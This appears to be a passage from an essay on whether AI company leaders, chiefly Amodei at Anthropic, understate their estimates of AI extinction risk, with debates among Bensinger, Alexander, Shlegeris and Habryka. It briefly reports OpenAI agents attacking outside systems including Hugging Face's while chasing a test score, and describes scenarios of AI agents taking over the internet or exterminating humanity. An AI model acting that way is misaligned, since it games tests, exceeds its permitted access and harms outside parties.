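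Candor can also fail when nobody suspects an ulterior motive. After the psychologist Steven Pinker posted skeptical comments about AI doom, Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and published a list of arguments instead. One was that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, because every system is good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that each generation of AI had been more capable than the last, including at tasks Pinker had doubted it would manage, and that nothing suggests progress must stop at the human level. He also called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonorable and said he would enjoy watching him squirm on a stage. This candor about Pinker himself gave him an easy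 reason to feel insulted rather than persuaded.

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, answered in November. He began by quoting the most lurid passage of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander had co-written, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He then reported Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, one in five to one in three, and noted that 2027 was the scenario's most likely year and about six weeks away. But the quoted passage sets the killing in mid-2030, and 2027 was the authors' most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Alexander's numbers were in print and Pinker repeated them correctly, yet a reader could easily think that Alexander expected everyone to die the following year.

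## The charge that AI companies and funders play down the danger

Coxon complained in September 2026 that executives who sounded sensible in the press had expressed fear to him in private. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had made a broader charge on X that spring. Asked what bad things effective altruists had done about AI risk, he mentioned the money and recruits they had given two leading AI companies, and then the way they talk. He thought they tended to be "extremely strategic and game-playing" in public instead of simply reporting their impressions, and used modesty about what anyone can know to dismiss views they found unpalatable.

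### The exchange of spring 2026

Bensinger was thinking mainly of Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", those in or around the funder Open Philanthropy. On his account, they expect vastly superhuman AI soon but think a good scientist should worry only about dangers that are already visible. He says they assume that alignment is under control until someone proves otherwise, and that governments can't cooperate until someone proves they can. He says they also want worried people to play down their concerns together, so that nobody looks like an alarmist and they still have influence when an important moment comes. He thought ordinary academics would have done better, because they know they are bad at political games and so would have been more likely to state their actual concerns.

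Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue. Karnofsky had put his p(doom) at 50% on his own blog and called the situation "terrifying". He had added that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development and demand a strong safety case before continuing. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He had also said he wished for another five to ten years but couldn't slow down while geopolitical adversaries built the same technology. Alexander concluded that the two men don't believe the situation is hopeless, and that this is why they don't call it hopeless.

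He accepted that Open Philanthropy chooses its public words carefully, and thought MIRI should have done the same. He thought MIRI had spent years telling investors that superintelligence would be immensely powerful and would then destroy the world, and that the investors had mostly heard the part about power. He also said he often met people who took AI risk seriously because of his writing after MIRI's had put them off. He thought Amodei's essays switch between alarm and reassurance partly because Amodei wants to reach such people and must show them that he isn't from MIRI.

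Buck Shlegeris, who talks regularly with the people Bensinger was describing, called both posts inaccurate about who believes what. He said researchers who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy around 2022, such as Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, had spent years thinking about dangers from systems that didn't exist yet and had never pressed him to play down his concerns. The main argument he knew of against giving MIRI more influence was that its beliefs were wrong and its arguments unpersuasive.

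Shlegeris thought Bensinger was closer to the truth about Anthropic. He agreed that its leaders distrust arguments about dangers nobody has observed, and he found it somewhat reasonable to accuse them of demanding more proof from advocates of a treaty than from their own engineers. But he thought Amodei had been reasonably honest. He believed Amodei sincerely puts the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5%, though Shlegeris considers that estimate indefensible. He also rejected Alexander's explanation of Amodei's style, arguing that most of Amodei's audience has never heard of MIRI and finds the warnings implausible anyway.

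Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, defended part of the charge. He thought Bensinger's post was something of a caricature, but a reasonably accurate one of Anthropic's leaders and, as far as he could guess, of the current head of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Shlegeris had been defending researchers who no longer worked there. Habryka also thought it artificial to separate Anthropic from effective altruism. By his count, roughly 55% of the movement's safety talent works at Anthropic, though another participant doubted this figure. Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and is married to one of Anthropic's founders, works there too. Employees tend to defer to their employer, so reticence among Anthropic's leaders could spread widely.

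Habryka added that Coefficient Giving's funding decisions had largely been meant to punish people who didn't communicate the way its main donor wanted. Shlegeris called this a poor summary, though he thought it was a shame that the funder had dropped Lightcone. Their experiences are compatible, since a funder that dislikes blunt campaigning would pressure people who run public platforms, and a researcher talking to its staff might never notice that pressure. But Habryka was inferring a motive from decisions that had hurt his own organization. The funder's written reasons for its grants would be better evidence.

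The two men also disagreed about Cotra. Habryka remembered her making remarks a few years earlier that resembled Bensinger's description, and Shlegeris remembered nothing of the kind. Each asked ChatGPT to search her writing. The searches turned up her request that readers of a draft report not share it widely "in a low bandwidth way", and her concern that a slicker version might attract interest in building more capable AI. Habryka thought this was some support, and Shlegeris thought it was none. Habryka was only about 75% confident that the remarks he remembered existed in writing, and he had no such complaint about Cotra now. People who know one another well could not agree on whether a colleague had been guarded, and a stranger reading press releases will have even less evidence.

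Both original posters then withdrew some of what they had said. Bensinger apologized for sounding harsher than he intended. He had quickly written the post as a follow-up to a remark that effective altruism's effect on AI risk was about 55% likely to be positive, then published it separately without that context. He called his wording about Amodei and the Open Philanthropy cluster "needlessly confusing and sloppy", admitted mixing sarcastic criticism into his summaries of their views, and accepted that many past and present staff are very reasonable. He still thought a culture of caginess had done real damage, but wasn't sure how much to blame Open Philanthropy rather than others, including MIRI's own circle.

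Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining other safety advocates. He had assumed that anything its communications staff said in a serious tone was MIRI's position. He narrowed the complaint to PauseAI, Bensinger and perhaps Yudkowsky. He also largely agreed with Shlegeris that Amodei doesn't find an AI takeover very plausible, though he thought Amodei saw a fairly high risk of something like permanent dictatorship. This agreement weakens one of his examples, because if much of Amodei's 25% refers to people misusing AI, it isn't a frank statement about AI killing everyone.

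### Measuring the candor gap

Bensinger argued that the quotations from Karnofsky and Amodei settled nothing, because anyone who digs will find a few alarming remarks. He proposed judging Anthropic by its average statement, "weighted by how visible Anthropic tries to make that statement", and asking whether this would adequately inform someone who knows nothing about the subject. Amodei had given his 25% estimate on stage because someone asked. Anthropic's home page has no urgent warning, and few people outside the field would know what Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" covers. Bensinger called the gap between Anthropic's average statement and the scariest paragraphs of Amodei's long January essay an "egregious candor gap".

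An invented company shows how the measure works and how much depends on which statements it includes.

| Statements in one year | Views the company sought | Chance of extinction a reader would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 product announcements | 200 million | 0% |
| One long essay on risk | 10 million | 10% |
| One answer in an interview | 2 million | 25% |

The weighted average is (200 × 0% + 10 × 10% + 2 × 25%) / 212, or about 0.7%. If only the essay and the interview count, it is 12.5%. Alexander's test, whether the speaker has ever said it, gives 25% from the same statements.

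Leaving out the product announcements seems fairer if the complaint is that the company hides its beliefs. Customers reading about a spreadsheet feature don't expect the company's views on extinction, so they infer nothing from the silence. But Bensinger also argued that a company building something it considers potentially catastrophic has a duty to warn people loudly, whether or not they ask. A cigarette maker that mentions cancer only in its annual report hasn't concealed the danger, but it hasn't properly warned smokers. The announcements do count for this second complaint, because they reach the company's audience.

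Defenders can therefore refute the first complaint without answering the second. Karnofsky's blog shows that he didn't hide his estimate, but not that Open Philanthropy did enough to tell the public. Bensinger wasn't thinking mainly of Karnofsky's public statements when he wrote his post.

Bensinger's measure counts the emphasis a company chooses, so it doesn't blame the company for what journalists do, but it can miss what readers learn. The January essay was very long, and summaries of it differed in emphasis. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), based on an advance copy, opened with Amodei's warning of "real danger" and civilization-level damage. The next day in Fortune, Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. A summary on X that drew three million views presented Amodei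 as the reasonable man between two extremes. Someone who read only that summary would be much less alarmed than an Axios reader.

Researchers could measure the effect on readers by randomly assigning people to read Anthropic's home page, the January essay or a transcript of the interview, then asking what chance the author gives of AI killing most people. They should compare the guesses with Amodei's own answer to the same question. If readers guess 2% and he says 15%, his words are too mild for his beliefs. If their guesses are higher than his answer, his words are too strong, and meeting Bensinger's demand for louder warnings would make the error worse.

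### What Amodei's essays tell the public

Amodei's first long essay on AI, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), described how powerful AI could benefit medicine, poverty reduction, peace and meaningful work. EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* quotes his reason for writing it, which was that people need an inspiring vision as well as a plan to fight fires. He thought fear motivates people but isn't enough, so "we need hope as well". He later added that both enthusiasts for faster AI and safety advocates had failed to give people something to fight for.

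A LessWrong reader complained that Amodei had published so little that named the danger directly, whereas OpenAI's page about aligning superintelligence had mentioned extinction in its second paragraph. Others pointed out that he starts the essay by saying how much he worries about risks, that he called existential risk a serious possibility in his 2023 testimony to Congress, and that he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. One defender explained that the essay deliberately assumes developers have solved alignment. On that reading, it describes a good outcome without claiming that outcome is likely. That is a legitimate way to raise morale as long as readers notice the assumption, but it means they can't learn from the vision Anthropic became known for how likely things are to go that well.

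*The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 essay, was supposed to provide the other half. Amodei wrote that a competent security official would probably call the arrival of powerful AI the most serious national security threat in a century. He described how a model might decide to exterminate humanity, for example because it had absorbed stories of rebellious machines or taken a moral idea to an extreme. He wanted to "jolt people awake". However, he put these dangers under the heading "autonomy risks", said that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", and called humanity's odds good. He wrote that misalignment was a risk with a "measurable probability" but did not give a figure in the essay.

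Ryan Greenblatt objected that people who skimmed Amodei's essay might not realize what he thought was at stake. A substantial possibility that most humans die "should be jarring", Greenblatt wrote. He also thought Amodei strongly implied that Anthropic "has this covered" and would be taking reasonable risks if it went ahead with a small lead over its rivals. Greenblatt didn't believe that, and expected that many of Anthropic's safety staff didn't either. He wanted Amodei to separate what a reasonable government should do, given what Amodei knows, from what Amodei thinks is politically possible now.

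In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Amodei's use of "autonomy" instead of "AI takeover" or "everyone dies" gave people who don't want to listen an easy excuse not to. He also accused Amodei of caricaturing more worried people as believing that an AI must pursue one narrow goal obsessively. Their argument doesn't need that, because power is useful whether an AI has one goal or many. Even so, Mowshowitz considered Amodei's essay good in many respects and entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

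That consistency counts against the idea that Amodei was hiding his real view. But he also said that he was choosing his tone. He blamed sensational voices for the political backlash after 2023, and recommended discussing risks in a sober way that would hold up when fashions changed. His mild wording is therefore not much evidence that his estimate of the risk is low.

Amodei went further in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for binding rules and described the modest policies he had previously asked for as "not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible. He was acknowledging the distinction Greenblatt had asked him to draw. People who had taken Anthropic's earlier requests as a guide to what its chief executive thought necessary had been wrong. This is the best support for Bensinger's charge in Amodei's own writing, but it concerns policy, and he could want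 stronger rules without having a higher p(doom) than he has admitted.

Anthropic's warnings became more visible around the same time. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that month that the company wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. According to Quartz (2026), co-founder Jack Clark said on CNN that the situation was like driving a car with only a gas pedal. Bensinger had criticized Clark in 2024 for playing down the danger. By Bensinger's standard, a prime-time comparison that anyone can understand is much better than a paragraph deep in an essay.

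On September 12, days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published a much shorter essay calling for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It was 3,800 words long, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). His main demand, set in bold type, was that companies slow the pace at which they improve AI's capabilities. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents, while trying to score better on a test, had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to every leading company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic immediately committed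 to the outside evaluators.

This narrowed the gap between what Amodei asks for and what the danger would seem to require, but it did less to change how he describes the danger. He spelled out a disaster in which a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with the scale increasing from there. In the same week Hubinger, who works for him, wrote that AI could kill all humans. A senator who read only Amodei would picture something like a very expensive cyberattack.

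Amodei also explained why he had not favoured a pause earlier. He said one would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. If that was his view at the time, he was disagreeing with the people who wanted a pause rather than softening what he believed.

In November, Amodei (2026) tried to correct what he saw as a misunderstanding of the odds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risks depend on how companies build the technology and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make them "very small". He still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

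But "very small", like the researcher's 5% with a treaty, applies only if people make the right choices. A reader still doesn't know how likely he thinks those choices are, or how bad things get without them.

### OpenAI's leaders and its staff

There is a similar difference at OpenAI between the chief executive and the employees who speak out. After the Hugging Face incident, Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had enough time to "harden" against new capabilities. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that slowing down was necessary "to survive". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes both. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), published in September, quotes Jakub Pachocki, a senior OpenAI researcher, who believed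 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

Altman and Gao both support slowing down, but Altman's remark suggests a period of adjustment, while Gao's suggests a fight for humanity's survival. Altman may be softening his view, or he may be less worried than Gao. Employees who sign petitions and talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the gap between Altman and them is probably larger than the gap between him and the staff as a whole.

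A company can also be candid about the danger without favoring a slowdown led by companies. In June, the same week that Anthropic asked for the option to pause, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must decide the rules. This argument could be a way to avoid commitments, but it is also a respectable view about who should have the power.

### Telling softening from a lower estimate

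Much of the dispute over Anthropic depends on what Amodei believes. Shlegeris thinks Amodei puts the chance of AI takeover below 5%. If so, Amodei would misreport his opinion by saying, as Bensinger wants, that the technology has a high chance of killing everyone. If he privately puts the chance at 25%, he misleads the public by talking about botnets and good odds. Mild statements are consistent with either estimate, and Bensinger has misread one before, when he thought the risk MacAskill called "enormously important" might be a 1-in-10,000 one.

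Private statements could help, particularly ones that a speaker made before he had a company to protect. The 62-page record of Amodei's 2013 discussion with Yudkowsky is one example. Alexander also quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an ordinary OpenAI employee, worried about getting rival AI organizations to cooperate on safety. These show that his concern is old and real, but not how high his estimate of the risk is. Coxon's account of frightened executives bears more directly on softening, but he didn't say who they were or what odds they gave. Shlegeris's contrary account also rests on private conversations, though with different people, and an outsider can't check either account.

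Comparing what one person tells different audiences would be more revealing. Someone who sincerely puts the risk at 5% should say roughly 5% to senators, investors and friends, while someone who softens will give them different answers. Bensinger's most damaging quotation is of this kind. Amodei told lawmakers that the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" makes them hard to handle in policy, and suggested addressing more imminent risks first as practice. Yet in January 2026 he wrote that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could be one or two years away. He could sincerely hold both views at once only if he expected the worst risks to arrive long after the AI does. But people change their minds about timing, so the comparison is fair only between statements from the same period.

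Staff surveys would address the problem that only the boldest employees speak out. Quartz mentions that Anthropic surveyed 130 of its employees in March 2026, as part of the data it published on how AI is changing its work. A company that can do that can also ask its staff anonymously how likely they think AI is to kill most people within ten years. An outside body should run the survey, and executives should answer the same question separately. If the staff's median estimate were 20% and the company's public statements suggested 2%, the company would be misinforming people about what its own experts think, even if the chief executive sincerely disagreed with them.

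Bets are less useful than they seem for finding out what people believe about extinction. Nobody can collect after extinction, so a pessimist has to take the money first. Suppose someone offers Amodei $100 now in return for $200 in ten years if humanity survives. If he put the chance of extinction at 57%, he would expect to repay only $86. But with a bank loan at 4% a year he would owe $148, and expect to repay only $64. A pessimist and an optimist would both do better to borrow from the bank, so refusing the bet doesn't show which one someone is. Bets on earlier events, such as a billion-dollar attack by AI agents acting on their own, could be settled in time, but people who agree about such an attack may still disagree about extinction.

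Actions are good evidence of a person's beliefs only if people with different beliefs would act differently, as with Coxon's decision to leave before his equity vested. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is similar evidence, because he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and Alexander says this refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. Amodei's decision to keep building AI is less informative. He might think the risk is low, or he might think it is high but expect less careful companies and authoritarian states to build AI anyway.

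Amodei's call for a slowdown is similarly ambiguous, because an executive could make it out of fear or merely out of shrewdness. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in *Tech Policy Press*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it and preparing to sell shares. Altman and Elon Musk also responded favorably to the call. Amodei recommends pacing as a way to gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

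Some actions are better evidence than others of an executive's private estimate of the risk. Suppose, with rough numbers invented for illustration, that an outsider thinks an executive is equally likely to put the risk at 25% or at 3%. If 80% of executives at 25% would let in outside evaluators, and 70% of those at 3% would too, then letting them in raises the outsider's credence in the higher estimate only from 50% to 53%. A prominent extinction warning on the company's home page would be much stronger evidence. If 30% of executives at 25% would post one and only 1% of those at 3% would, seeing it would raise the credence to 97%. Its absence would lower the credence only to 41%, because most executives at 25% wouldn't post one either. So Bensinger can fairly say that the public is badly warned without such a banner, but he can't conclude much from its absence about what Amodei believes.

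The easiest evidence to get would be answers to precise questions. A senator could ask Amodei for the chance that AI kills most people by 2040 if companies carry on as they are, and for the chance if Congress enacts the rules he proposes. The senator could also ask which dangers make up the 25% that Amodei has already given. Amodei might still understate the risk, but he would have to do it in numbers that his staff could compare with what he tells them.
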